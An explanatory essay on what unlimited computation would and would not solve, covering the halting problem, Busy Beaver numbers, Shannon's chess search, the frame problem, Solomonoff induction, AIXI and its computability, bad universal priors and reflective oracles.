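# Would infinite computation make the hard problems of AI and cognition easy, and can finite agents reason about their own limits?

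## What does unlimited computation mean, and what makes a problem hard?

Computability theory studies which problems a mechanical procedure can solve. Computational complexity theory, which grew out of it in the 1960s, studies how much time and memory the solvable ones need. Both bear on artificial intelligence and the study of the mind because computers and people reason with limited resources. Removing those limits would make some tasks easy and leave others as hard as before, although planning far ahead, proving theorems and predicting what another agent will do all seem to be of the first kind. Distinguishing the two kinds requires a few definitions from logic and computer science.

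A computer can find the prime factors of a thousand-digit number by trying every smaller number as a divisor. The list is too long for any real machine, but it is finite, so a fast enough computer would reach the end with the answer. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes a different kind of problem. A sequence starts at 8. If a number is even, the next is found by multiplying it by three and halving the result; if it is odd, one is subtracted before halving. The sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, 202. The question is whether the odd numbers so far will ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. If they do, a fast computer will eventually reach that point. If they never do, the computer will keep going forever, and no stretch of the sequence, however long, can rule out that a later stretch will tip the balance.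 A probabilistic estimate puts the chance of this ever happening below one in 10 to the power of 224 million, but nobody has proved that it won't.

### Problems, programs and running time

In this field, a *problem* is a family of questions of one form, each with a right answer, such as "What are the prime factors of N?" for every whole number N. A *program* is a finite list of instructions, and it solves the problem if it stops with the right answer to every question in the family. A problem is *undecidable* if no program solves it. Only an infinite family of questions can be undecidable. A single yes-or-no question, such as the puzzle that starts from 8, always has a program that solves it, because either the program that prints "yes" or the program that prints "no" is correct, even if nobody can tell which.

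Mathematicians make the idea of a program exact with the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936. A head moves along an endless tape of squares, each marked 0 or 1. The machine is always in one of finitely many states. For each state and each symbol under the head, a table of rules specifies what to write, which way to move and which state comes next. One entry in the table may tell the machine to halt. Such a device would be slow, but it can compute anything an ordinary computer can.

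The *running time* of a program is the number of steps it takes as a function of n, the size of its input (for example, the number of digits). A running time that grows like n² is *polynomial*, and one that grows like 2ⁿ is *exponential*.

| n | n² steps | 2ⁿ steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,024 | a microsecond |
| 50 | 2,500 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
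| 100 | 10,000 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |

Faster hardware helps little with the exponential column, where a computer a thousand times as fast can handle an n only about ten larger. Computer scientists therefore count a problem as *tractable* if some program solves it in polynomial time. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2011) admits that this convention has silly cases, such as a program that takes n to the power of 10,000 steps, which is polynomial but useless. He defends the convention because it has matched practice remarkably often.

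Roughly speaking, P is the class of problems that programs can solve in polynomial time. Multiplication is in P. The school method needs about 10,000 single-digit products to multiply two 100-digit numbers. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a program can *check* in polynomial time, however hard they are to find. One multiplication confirms that 83 × 97 = 8,051, but someone given only 8,051 who tries the primes in order reaches 83 on the twenty-third attempt. For long numbers, all known methods of factoring on ordinary computers take more than polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP. Whether the two classes are the same is the field's most famous open question, and nearly all complexity theorists work on the assumption that they differ.

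The logician Kurt Gödel discussed a closely related question in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, which Aaronson retells. The problem is to decide whether a given statement has a proof of at most n symbols in a fixed formal system of mathematics. A computer can do this by checking all 2ⁿ strings of n bits. For n = 1,000, the universe would decay long before the search finished, but the search is finite. Without the length limit, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can determine for every statement whether it has a proof.

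### Three ways of lifting the limits

"Unlimited computation" can mean three things, which differ in what they can solve. An *arbitrarily large finite computer* has as much time and memory as a problem needs, but always a finite amount. It can solve exactly the problems that ordinary programs can solve when we ignore how much time and memory they use. *Computation in the limit* doesn't require a program to signal when it has finished. The program may revise its output any number of times, as long as the output eventually becomes correct and stays correct, though nobody can tell when this has happened. A *halting oracle* is an imagined device that determines whether any given ordinary program will ever stop. A machine equipped with one is a *hypercomputer*, which nobody knows how to build.

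The halting problem is to decide whether a given program ever stops. The finite computer can run the program and report that it stops if it does, but if the program runs forever, running it will never show this. Computation in the limit outputs "runs forever" at the start, runs the program, and changes the output to "stops" if the program stops. It revises its output at most once, and its final output is always correct, but an observer who still sees "runs forever" after a million years cannot know whether that output will change. The oracle gives the correct answer at once. By a classical theorem, the limit lemma, a program can solve in the limit exactly the problems that a machine with a halting oracle can solve, but the answer is known to be final only with the oracle.

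### The halting theorem

Why can no cleverer program do the oracle's work? Turing's argument, in its modern form, needs four steps.

1. Suppose there is a program H that takes any program p and any input x, always stops, and prints "stops" if p stops on x and "runs forever" if p does not.
2. Use H to write another program, D. Given the text of a program p, D applies H to p with p's own text as the input. If H prints "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H prints "runs forever", D stops.
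3. Run D on its own text. If D stops, then H printed "runs forever" about this very run, and H was wrong. If D runs forever, then H printed "stops", and H was wrong again.
4. H was correct by assumption, so there is no such H.

The argument doesn't depend on how long H takes or how much memory it uses, so even an arbitrarily large finite computer wouldn't help. No single method can determine, for every program, whether it stops, but the theorem doesn't show that the answer is unknowable for any particular program. Many programs stop quickly or fall into loops that are easy to spot.

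The same four steps apply when H and D can both consult a halting oracle and p ranges over programs that may consult one too. D still does the opposite of whatever H prints, so H still fails. A hypercomputer with a halting oracle can therefore decide whether ordinary programs halt, but not whether programs that run on such a hypercomputer halt. A stronger oracle could decide that, but not whether machines that use the stronger oracle halt, and so on without end.

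In *Striking new Beeping Busy Beaver champion*, Aaronson describes Turing machines that beep whenever they enter one particular state. Deciding whether such a machine ever beeps for the last time is a problem one level above halting. With a halting oracle, we can ask whether the machine will beep again after step 1, then after step 2, and so on. If there is a last beep, this questioning eventually finds it, but if the beeps go on forever, so does the questioning. In the same way, running a program on an ordinary computer eventually shows that it halts if it does, but never shows that it runs forever.

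### The Busy Beaver numbers

In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó used a game to give a simple example of something no program can compute. Some Turing machines with n states eventually halt when started on a tape full of zeros, and others run forever. The n-th *Busy Beaver number* is the largest number of steps that any of the halting machines takes. It is 1 for one state, 6 for two, 21 for three, 107 for four and 47,176,870 for five.

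Each Busy Beaver number is an ordinary whole number, yet no program can compute them all. A program that could would solve the halting problem for these machines, which is impossible. It could run any machine with n states for as many steps as the n-th Busy Beaver number, and a machine that had not halted by then never would. Aaronson points out in *The Busy Beaver Frontier* that any upper bound would work as well as the exact value. The numbers must therefore outgrow every computable function, since a computable function that stayed above them would also solve the halting problem.

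The history of the fifth value shows why running machines is not enough. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. This proved only that the fifth value is at least that large, because other machines were still running and any of them might have halted later and taken the record. The record behaved like a computation in the limit. It reached its final value in 1989, but nobody could know it was final until thirty-five years later. Allen Brady, who had proved the fourth value, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the fifth.

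An online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge, most of whose members had no academic post, proved it in 2024. There are nearly 17 trillion five-state machines. Blanchard and colleagues describe how the team cut these to 181,385,789 by filling in each of a machine's rules only when the machine first needed it, so machines that differed only in rules they never used counted as one case. The machines that halt were easy to settle, because a modern computer can run 47 million steps quickly. For the rest, the team wrote "deciders", programs that prove that large groups of machines run forever. Most deciders look for a collection of situations (state, head position and tape) that includes the machine's starting situation, contains no halting situation, and has no step leading out of it. If such a collection exists, the machine can never halt, and this can be shown without running it.

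No decider worked on thirteen of the machines, so they needed individual proofs. One of them, Skelet #1, does settle into a repeating cycle, but only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps. Plain simulation at a billion steps a second would take some 10³⁵ years to reach it. Quanta Magazine's *With Fifth Busy Beaver, Researchers Approach Computation’s Limits* reports that the cycle itself is more than eight billion steps long. The cycle's discoverers used a simulation method that skips long regular stretches, and one of them was unsure of the result for months. Coq, a proof assistant, removed such doubts, because it accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones. On 10 May 2024 a contributor known only as mxdys announced a complete Coq proof, which takes about 45 minutes to check on 13 processor cores. *TMBR* (2026), on the community's own BusyBeaverWiki, reports that contributors finished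 translating the proof into a second proof assistant, Lean, in July 2026, and that they made most of the translation with the AI system Claude.

The sixth Busy Beaver number may be too hard to determine. The puzzle that starts from 8 describes the behaviour of a six-state machine, Antihydra, which halts if and only if the odd numbers ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. Proving the sixth number would require settling that puzzle and others like it. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* counted 608 undecided machines at the end of October 2026, after setting aside equivalent ones. Among six-state machines that halt, the longest known run exceeds a tower of powers 10^10^10^… with eleven million tens. One 25-state machine halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. The conjecture, unproved since 1742, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. For large enough numbers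 of states, Gödel's theorems imply that even the standard axioms of mathematics, if they are sound, do not determine the Busy Beaver numbers. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* puts the start of this range at 215 states or fewer. The page is a community record without peer review, but a proof assistant has checked the machine behind that figure.

### Five sources of difficulty

Factoring and finding Gödel's thousand-symbol proofs are hard because they require *too much search*. The answer, if there is one, is in a finite list of candidates, and a program can recognise it, so the only difficulty is the length of the list. Chess is hard for the same reason. A large enough finite computer would remove this difficulty completely.

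Unlimited computation does not remove *undecidability*. No general method can solve the halting problem, however much finite time and memory it has. A halting oracle can solve it, but machines that use the oracle have their own halting problem, which they cannot solve.

None of the three idealisations can supply *missing information*. Suppose someone has disguised a five-letter word by shifting each letter along the alphabet by a secret amount, chosen at random for each letter separately. There are 11,881,376 strings of five letters, and each turns into the disguised text under exactly one choice of shifts. An unlimited computer can list them all and remove those that are not words, but thousands remain, and the disguised text contains no evidence favouring one over another. A halting oracle does not help either, because the question is not about what any program does.

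Search also needs a test for success, and sometimes nobody has supplied one. A large enough computer could run through every park design that fits a plot of land, but no design counts as the best until someone decides what makes a park good. This is the difficulty of an *unstated goal*. When people know what they want but haven't said it, the difficulty is partly one of missing information. There may be no fact yet to find if they haven't made up their minds.

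*Lack of understanding* can remain even when we have the correct answer. Running Marxen and Buntrock's machine shows that it halts after 47,176,870 steps, but not why. According to an analysis by Pascal Michel that Aaronson reports, the machine keeps a number x on its tape, starting from 0, and looks at the remainder when x is divided by 3. If the remainder is 0, it replaces x by (5x + 18)/3; if 1, by (5x + 22)/3; if 2, it halts. The number goes to 6, 16, 34, 64 and, at the fourteenth replacement, 12,284, which leaves remainder 2. Someone who knows this rule, and not just the step count, can predict the halt with pencil and paper and can also work out that starting from 1 would have led to 9, 21, 41 and an early stop.

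## Which hard problems would unlimited computation solve?

### Chess, from Poe to Deep Blue

In April 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued in the Southern Literary Messenger that no machine could play chess. He was writing about the Turk, a supposed chess automaton he had seen in Richmond, Virginia, and he was right that a man was hiding inside it. But he also made a general argument, which History of Information reprints. In a calculation like those Charles Babbage's engine performed, the data determine the first step and each step determines the next, so gears can follow the sequence to the answer. In chess, no move determines the one after it, and even if the machine had a fixed plan, its opponent's free choices would upset it. Poe thought the point could be proved mathematically.

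Poe overlooked that the rules of chess allow the opponent only a finite list of replies, and a machine can prepare an answer to each. Shannon (1950) described the complete procedure in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*. The machine lists every legal move, every reply to each, and so on to the end of every possible game. Every game ends, because fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move make a draw. The machine marks each final position as a win, a draw or a loss for White, then works backwards. A position with White to move gets the best mark among the positions that can follow it, and a position with Black to move gets the worst. Once the marks reach the position on the board, the machine can identify the best moves.

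Shannon also estimated how much computation this would take. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives about a thousand possibilities, and forty such pairs give 10¹²⁰ lines of play. He wrote that at one line per microsecond, the first move would take more than 10⁹⁰ years, though the division actually gives about 3 × 10¹⁰⁶. The computer scientist Hsu (2025) estimates in his lecture slides, *Shannon's 1950 chess paper*, that modern hardware is about a hundred million times as fast as Shannon assumed, which reduces the corrected figure to some 10⁹⁸ years. A table with the right move for every position would need roughly 10⁴³ entries.

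Poe also argued that the Turk could not be a machine because it sometimes lost, and a true chess machine would always win. Shannon called this a non sequitur, since a machine that wins sometimes is far easier to build than one that always wins. If the starting position is a draw, as master games suggest, even a perfect player would not always win, because a perfect opponent could draw every game.

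Shannon proposed that a practical machine look only a few moves ahead and score the resulting positions, with 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight, 1 for a pawn, and small corrections for things like mobility. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, forty-seven years after Shannon's paper. Faster hardware accounts for only part of the progress in between. Programmers also found alpha-beta pruning, which gets the same result from fewer positions. In an example of Shannon's, White has three moves, Black has three replies to each, and Black's best replies leave White with scores of +1, −7 and −6. Once a program has worked out the +1, it can drop the second move as soon as it meets the reply worth −7 and skip the other replies, because White will never choose that move. At best, pruning reduces the number of lines to about its square root, and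 the 10⁶⁰ that remain are still far too many for perfect play.

Hutter (2003) observes in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that unlimited computation would make it trivial to play perfect chess but not to drive a car, because nobody has defined the problem of driving well enough for a program to search for a solution. A well-known puzzle about robots includes both difficulties that unlimited computation would remove and difficulties in defining the problem.

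### The frame problem

*Cognitive Wheels* (Dennett, 1984) describes three robots. R1 learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out. R1 knows the bomb is also on the wagon, but hasn't worked out that pulling the wagon out will bring the bomb with it. Its successor, R1D1, deduces the consequences of an action before acting. It has just proved that pulling the wagon out won't change the colour of the walls, and is proving something about the wheels when the bomb explodes. R2D1 sorts consequences into relevant and irrelevant ones, but its bomb explodes while it is still listing the ones to ignore.

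Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, defines the frame problem as the difficulty of explaining how a system without magic can respond to what is relevant in its context. Unlimited computation would remove this difficulty. Suppose the robot R1D1 can perform a hundred actions, considers plans of five actions, and can describe a thousand features of the room. That makes ten billion plans and ten trillion consequences to check. A large and fast enough finite computer would check them all before the fuse burns down. It would find the bomb's new position along with the colour of the walls, so R1D1 would need no sense of relevance.

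John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who coined the term, meant something narrower by it. A robot that reasons by logic needs statements about what each action leaves unchanged, such as "if a block is blue and I move it, it is still blue". With a hundred actions and a thousand features, it needs up to 100,000 such statements. A big memory can hold them, but someone has to supply them and get them right. "Blue things stay blue", for example, can be false where there is paint. Early designers tried a default rule that nothing changes except what an action's description lists. Dennett points out that this repeats R1's mistake. If the description of pulling the wagon mentions only the wagon, the rule implies that the bomb stays in the room, and a computer that draws every possible conclusion from the rule will draw that false one too. A tidier notation gives each feature a single rule listing all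 the actions that can change it, but someone still has to make the list complete.

More search can even make matters worse. McCarthy imagined giving someone the old puzzle of ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river in a small boat. The solver suggests walking to a bridge, since nobody said there wasn't one. When bridges are ruled out, he proposes a helicopter, then a winged horse. A faster solver would only think of more ways to avoid the intended problem.

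Could the robot learn from experience what its actions change? Dennett replies that the frame problem would survive even a complete solution to the problem of induction, which is how to draw the right conclusions about the future from past observations. Give R1D1 the correct probability of everything, including a 0.997 chance that the bomb stays on the moving wagon, and it still has to find that one fact among countless others. This is a strong objection for a robot with a minute to spare. With unlimited computation the finding is only search, so the reply loses its force, and what is left of the frame problem is induction itself. (Dennett might not be impressed. He denies that a creature which needs a million years to solve a problem is intelligent at all.)

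### Solomonoff induction

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a general method of prediction. Write the observations as a string of 0s and 1s, and let every program that prints such a string count as a hypothesis about where it came from. Take a universal machine U, one that can run any program, and feed it the results of coin flips. The chance that the flips spell out a particular program of n bits is 2⁻ⁿ. The *universal prior* of a string x is the chance that the output of U begins with x. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, write it as

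```
M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|),  over every program p whose output begins with x
```

where |p| is the length of p in bits. To predict whether the next symbol is a 1, divide M(x followed by 1) by M(x). Programs that disagree with the observations drop out of both sums, and among the rest each extra bit of length halves a program's weight.

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that there are only three programs. One has 3 bits and prints 0 for ever; one has 5 bits and prints 01 over and over; one has 8 bits and prints 0101 and then nothing but 1s. Their weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/256, or 32 : 8 : 1. The true sequence is 010101…

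- After the first 0 all three still fit. The chance of a 1 next is (8 + 1)/41, about 22 per cent, so the method expects another 0 and is mostly wrong. The 1 eliminates the 3-bit program.
- The remaining two programs agree on the third and fourth symbols, so the predictions are certain and correct.
- For the fifth symbol the chance of a 0 is 8/9. The 0 arrives, the 8-bit program drops out, and every later prediction is correct.

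If the error at each step is one minus the probability assigned to the symbol that appeared, the errors here are 0.78 and 0.11, which add up to 0.89.

There is a limit on this total however long the sequence runs. Let K be the length of the shortest program that prints the true sequence. That program alone contributes 2⁻ᴷ to M, so the probability of the observed string never falls below 2⁻ᴷ. But this probability is also the product of the probabilities at the separate steps, up to a constant factor that only helps. Taking logarithms, and using the fact that 1 − a is never more than −ln a, we get the bound in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011):

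```
total error ≤ K × ln 2 ≈ 0.69 K
```

For the 5-bit program the limit is 3.47, which is above 0.89. For a true program of 1,000 bits it is 693, so at most 1,386 symbols in an infinite sequence can be surprising, meaning that they were given a probability below one half. The bound does not limit how late these surprises can come, because a short program can print a billion 0s and then switch to 1s.

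A similar result covers random sources, such as a biased coin, as long as some program can compute their probabilities. Solomonoff published it fourteen years after the theory (*New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*). Let K be the length of the shortest program for the true probabilities, and let the error at each step be the squared difference between the predicted and true probability. The *Treatise* shows that the expected total error is at most K × ln 2 plus a constant. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) has half of K × ln 2, because it counts only the error in the probability of a 1, while the *Treatise* also counts the error in the probability of a 0. K depends on the choice of U, which can matter a great deal for short sequences.

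M(x) can be approximated by running all programs in parallel and adding each program's weight to a running total once it has printed x. The total climbs towards M(x), but nobody can tell how far it has to go, because a short program that is still running may or may not eventually print x. A prediction is the ratio of two such totals, so it is computed in the limit, and its estimates can rise or fall along the way.

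Leike and Hutter prove that no program can compute M, using an argument similar to Turing's halting argument. If a program could compute M, another program could use it to print, at every step, whichever symbol M assigns the lower probability. Each symbol would then have a probability of at most one half, so the probability of the whole string would shrink towards zero as the string grew. But a program of some fixed length K would generate the string, so the string's probability could never fall below 2⁻ᴷ, which is a contradiction.

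The method becomes harder still if we change its definition slightly to exclude programs that print a few symbols and then run forever without printing more. This requires knowing whether a program will keep printing, which is as hard as knowing whether a Turing machine has beeped for the last time. For some choices of U, even computation in the limit cannot evaluate this version.

### AIXI

Prediction alone does not tell a robot what to do. Hutter's agent AIXI combines Solomonoff's weights with a search like Shannon's. At each step it performs an action a and receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward r. In the version that lives for m steps, it chooses its action at step t as follows:

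```
best action = argmax  Σ   max    Σ    …  max  Σ  (rₜ + … + rₘ) × ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ)
                aₜ    eₜ  aₜ₊₁  eₜ₊₁     aₘ   eₘ
```

The equation is easiest to read from right to left. The term ξ is the universal prior adapted to an agent that acts. For one possible future, with all its actions and percepts up to step m, it adds up 2^(−|q|) over every program q that would answer the actions a₁…aₘ with the percepts e₁…eₘ. Programs that contradict the agent's past contribute nothing. The bracket is the reward this future would bring from now on. The equation multiplies this reward by ξ, and the last Σ adds up the products over everything the agent might perceive at step m. The resulting sums rank actions in the same order as their expected reward. The "max" before the Σ picks the best final action. Pairs of "max" and Σ repeat back to the present, where "argmax" returns the action with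 the highest value. Shannon's backward search has the same structure, except that a chess program assumes the worst reply and AIXI averages over all replies.

Suppose AIXI has one step left and only two programs fit its history. A 5-bit program gives a reward of 1 for going left and nothing for going right. An 8-bit program gives 10 for going right and nothing for going left. The 5-bit program is eight times as probable, so the expected reward is 8/9 for going left and 10/9 for going right. AIXI therefore goes right, although the more probable program gives no reward for it.

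AIXI needs no statements about what stays the same when it acts. Each program q determines what every action changes and leaves unchanged, and the agent's experience rules out the wrong programs, so a designer doesn't have to. But the agent would have little except the prior to go on the first time it entered a room with a bomb. Somebody also has to supply the reward, and in the equation the agent is outside the world it acts on.

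Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, work out how much computation it takes to choose the best action, or one close to it. If the designers know the rules of the world and a program can compute them, a large enough finite computer can find an action within any chosen margin of the best. This holds even for an endless future if later rewards are discounted so that, beyond some point, they cannot add up to more than the margin. When the world is unknown, a program can find a near-best action only in the limit, which means that its answer eventually stops changing but there may be no way to tell when it has. Finding an exactly best action is harder because two actions may have the same value, and ever better estimates will never show that they are equal.

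Leike and Hutter also found a flaw in the original definition of AIXI for an endless future, which counted rewards only in histories that never end. If one action gives a reward of 1 and then ends the world, and another gives almost no reward but lets the world go on forever without further reward, the original AIXI chooses the second. Under that definition, and for some choices of U, even near-best actions cannot be computed in the limit. Leike and Hutter's revised definition counts every reward received and makes near-best actions computable in the limit.

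Under either definition, no ordinary program can be AIXI, because some world could simulate the program and reward only actions the program does not take.

### Universal methods that stop

Some universal methods can run on a finite computer. Leonid Levin published the best known of them, Levin search, in 1973 (Chedid, 2017, *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*). It solves problems whose answers are quick to check, such as factoring. It runs all programs at once, gives each n-bit program a 2⁻ⁿ share of the time, tests each program's output, and stops at the first correct answer. If an n-bit program needs T steps to find the answer and check it, Levin search needs at most 2ⁿ × T steps.

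The 2ⁿ slowdown, where n is the program's length in bits, does not grow with the number being factored. So if any program can factor in polynomial time, Levin search can too, and we can write Levin search today without knowing which program it will find. But if the best program takes one second, the search may take twelve days when that program has 20 bits and 4 × 10²² years when it has 100.

Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, reduces the multiplying factor to 5 and drops the requirement that answers be easy to check. His algorithm spends a tenth of its time listing mathematical proofs to find ones showing that a program solves the problem within some time limit. It spends another tenth calculating those limits for the given input, and the remaining eight tenths running the program with the lowest limit found so far. On large enough inputs,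 it is at most about five times slower than the fastest program with a provable and quickly computable time limit. But finding the proof adds a fixed number of steps, a constant Hutter calls "tremendous". This number doubles with every bit of the proof's length, so for a 1,000-bit proof it has more than 300 digits.

AIXItl applies the idea of a limited search to AIXI. It considers only programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps per action. Before it starts, it searches for proofs that particular programs never overestimate the reward they will earn. At each step it runs all the programs that passed, each of which outputs an action and an estimate, and performs the action with the highest estimate. In Hutter's ordering of agents by intelligence, AIXItl is at least as good as any other agent limited to l bits and t steps per action, but it needs about t × 2ˡ steps per action itself.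 *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* explains that there may be no agent that matches all others without using more time than they do, so the realistic aim is a constant multiple of t. For AIXItl the constant is 2ˡ, which is about 10³⁰¹ when l = 1,000, the length of about 125 characters of text.

| Task | What is enough to solve it |
|---|---|
| Perfect chess | A large finite computer |
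| Levin search, if an answer exists | A large finite computer |
| AIXItl's choice of action | A large finite computer |
| Near-best action in a known, computable world | A large finite computer |
| Solomonoff's predictions | Computation in the limit |
| Near-best action for AIXI, revised definition | Computation in the limit |
| Exactly best action for AIXI, revised definition | Computation in the limit with a halting oracle |

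### What a designer gains

An unbounded solution turns a vague task into a definite one. Poe could argue that no machine could play chess because he had no description of what such a machine would have to do. Shannon provided a standard of perfect play, so people could ask how far a feasible program fell short of it. Hutter likewise proposes AIXI as a definition of the AI problem, and some AI alignment researchers look for unbounded solutions to their own problems for the same reason. The universal methods don't help with a task that nobody has specified, as Hutter acknowledges about his fast algorithm.

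The definition seems to help people build something only if it can be cut down. Shannon's could, since a search that stops after a few moves and estimates the rest plays recognisable chess, and it plays better as it looks further ahead. Levin search has also had some practical successes when used with care, according to Hutter, and Leike and Hutter credit AIXI with inspiring "some impressive applications". AIXItl itself is much harder to cut down. Limiting it to programs of 30 bits would reduce the number of candidates to about a billion per action, which a computer could manage if t were small. But 30 bits is less than four characters of text, which is too short for a program that can drive a car.

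## Which problems would stay hard however fast the computer?

### Evidence that cannot decide

Suppose a patient has one of two diseases. Disease A is three times as common as disease B, and both cause a fever in nine patients out of ten. The patient has a fever. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives the new odds:

```
odds of A to B after = odds before × P(evidence if A) / P(evidence if B)
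```

The odds of A over B are 3 × 0.9/0.9 = 3, the same as before anyone took the patient's temperature. A fast computer can help to work out the two probabilities in that ratio, which may take a huge calculation when the hypotheses are complicated, but if they are equal, the odds don't change. A blood test could change them. If it is positive for 10 per cent of people with A and 80 per cent of people with B, a positive result gives odds of 3 × 0.1/0.8 = 0.375, so B is now more likely. An unlimited computer could choose the most informative test from a list, but it couldn't supply the result without a sample of the patient's blood.

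Weather forecasters have plenty of relevant evidence, but it loses its value quickly because small errors grow exponentially in a chaotic system. Suppose an error in the temperature doubles every day, and a forecast becomes useless once it is off by 3.2 degrees.

| Error in today's measurement | Days until the forecast is useless |
|---|---|
| 0.1 degrees | 5 |
| 0.0001 degrees | about 15 |
| 0.0000001 degrees | about 25 |

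Each thousandfold improvement in measurement precision extends the forecast by about ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. A forecast for a year would require a temperature measurement correct to about 4 × 10⁻¹¹⁰ degrees. Temperature is an average over the motion of many molecules, so it has no meaning at that precision.

Measurement can limit a forecast even when the calculation is trivial. Suppose we double a number between 0 and 1 every day and drop the whole-number part. Starting from 0.300000 and from 0.300001, the results differ by about 0.001 after ten days and by about half the range after nineteen. In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, so each day brings a new digit of the starting number to the front. Once the measured digits run out, a faster computer cannot extend the forecast.

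More computing power would still improve real forecasts. It would remove the errors from rounding and from dividing the atmosphere into coarse blocks. Forecasters could also run the forecast from every starting state that fits the measurements and report the share in which it rains. But the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small eddies double faster than errors in large weather systems. If he was right, each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the one before, and there may be a limit to how far ahead the weather can be forecast.

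### Bad universal priors

When the evidence doesn't favor one hypothesis over another, the answer depends on their prior odds. In Solomonoff induction, these odds come from the universal prior, which depends on the universal machine U. For pure prediction, if the true sequence is computable, choosing a different U changes the total number of errors by at most a constant, because a fixed-length translator lets one machine run another's programs. AIXI has no such guarantee, because its actions determine what evidence it will see.

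Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, construct a prior that stops AIXI from exploring. Pick any habit that a program can follow, such as always pressing the left button. Let ξ be an ordinary universal prior, and let ν be a world that behaves just as ξ predicts while the agent keeps to the habit, but gives no reward ever again after the first lapse. Then mix the two:

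```
ξ′ = ½ ν + (ε/2) ξ
```

ξ′ counts as a universal prior because it still gives every computable world some weight. With ε = 0.01, about 99 per cent of the weight is on ν. If total reward ranges from 0 to 1, the expected reward from breaking the habit is less than 0.01, since only the remaining 1 per cent of the weight allows any reward afterwards. AIXI therefore keeps pressing the left button as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. Pressing it never provides evidence against ν, because ν and ξ predict the same percepts for an agent that keeps to the habit. The ratio in Bayes' rule is therefore 1 at every step, and the weight on ν stays at 99 per cent.

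Suppose the task is to predict a sequence of bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer, and the habit gets only every third bit right. AIXI with this prior earns a third of the available reward forever, while an agent that flips a coin earns half. AIXI's calculations contain no mistakes, so more computing power wouldn't help.

The result also undermines claims that AIXI is optimal. Hutter had proved that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every computable world and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every agent has this property, even one that never acts. If an agent and a rival ever act differently, some computable world leads up to the first situation where they do, then always rewards the agent and never the rival. The rival therefore cannot do at least as well in every world.

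Hutter and Shane Legg devised a measure of intelligence that averages an agent's reward over all computable worlds, weighted by the universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if it uses the same U as the measure. If the two use different ones, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the lowest, and for some choices of U an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the highest. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence.

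Nobody would choose such a perverse machine on purpose, and Leike and Hutter agree that it is unnatural, but no one has found a good definition of a natural machine. We might require that programs for some reference machine need only a few extra bits to run on U. The machine behind the prior with ε = 0.01 passes this test easily, because it needs at most seven extra bits. Also requiring a short translator in the other direction would rule out complicated habits but not simple ones, and someone would still have to choose the reference machine.

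Changing the agent may work better than searching for the right prior. With *Thompson sampling*, the agent picks one world at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if that world were the real one, and then picks again. It will sometimes press the right button because it has picked a world where that button gives reward. But one agent that provably learns to do well on average, whatever its prior, has to explore by taking actions that it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous. If a button ends all reward, an agent without other evidence can find this out only by pressing it.

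### Two ideal agents

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first player wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, imagine that both players are programs with unlimited computing power and that each knows the other's code. The first could run the second's program to predict its choice, but that program runs the first's program, which runs the second's, and neither ever finishes. There is also no correct prediction for them to find. If the second player could predict that the first will show heads, it would show tails, but if the first could predict that, it would show tails too.

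A halting oracle doesn't help when the opponent has one too. AIXI has the same problem. Its hypotheses are ordinary programs, but AIXI itself is uncomputable, so none of them describes a world that contains a second AIXI.

A form of this difficulty also arises in game theory. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players who learn by Bayes' rule in an endlessly repeated game will come close to a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Each player must start by assigning some positive probability, a "grain of truth", to the strategies the others actually use. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best replies of players who expect others to use strategies from that class.

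Small examples are easy to find. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. One class of strategies cooperates until a chosen round, or until the opponent defects, and defects from then on. The best reply to an opponent using a strategy in this class is also in the class. But if we add tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best reply may lie outside the class.

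*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) solves the grain of truth problem with a *reflective oracle*, a device that Fallenstein and colleagues had introduced. The oracle answers questions of the form "Is the probability that program T prints 1 greater than p?", where T may consult the same oracle. It must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller. If the two are equal, it may answer at random.

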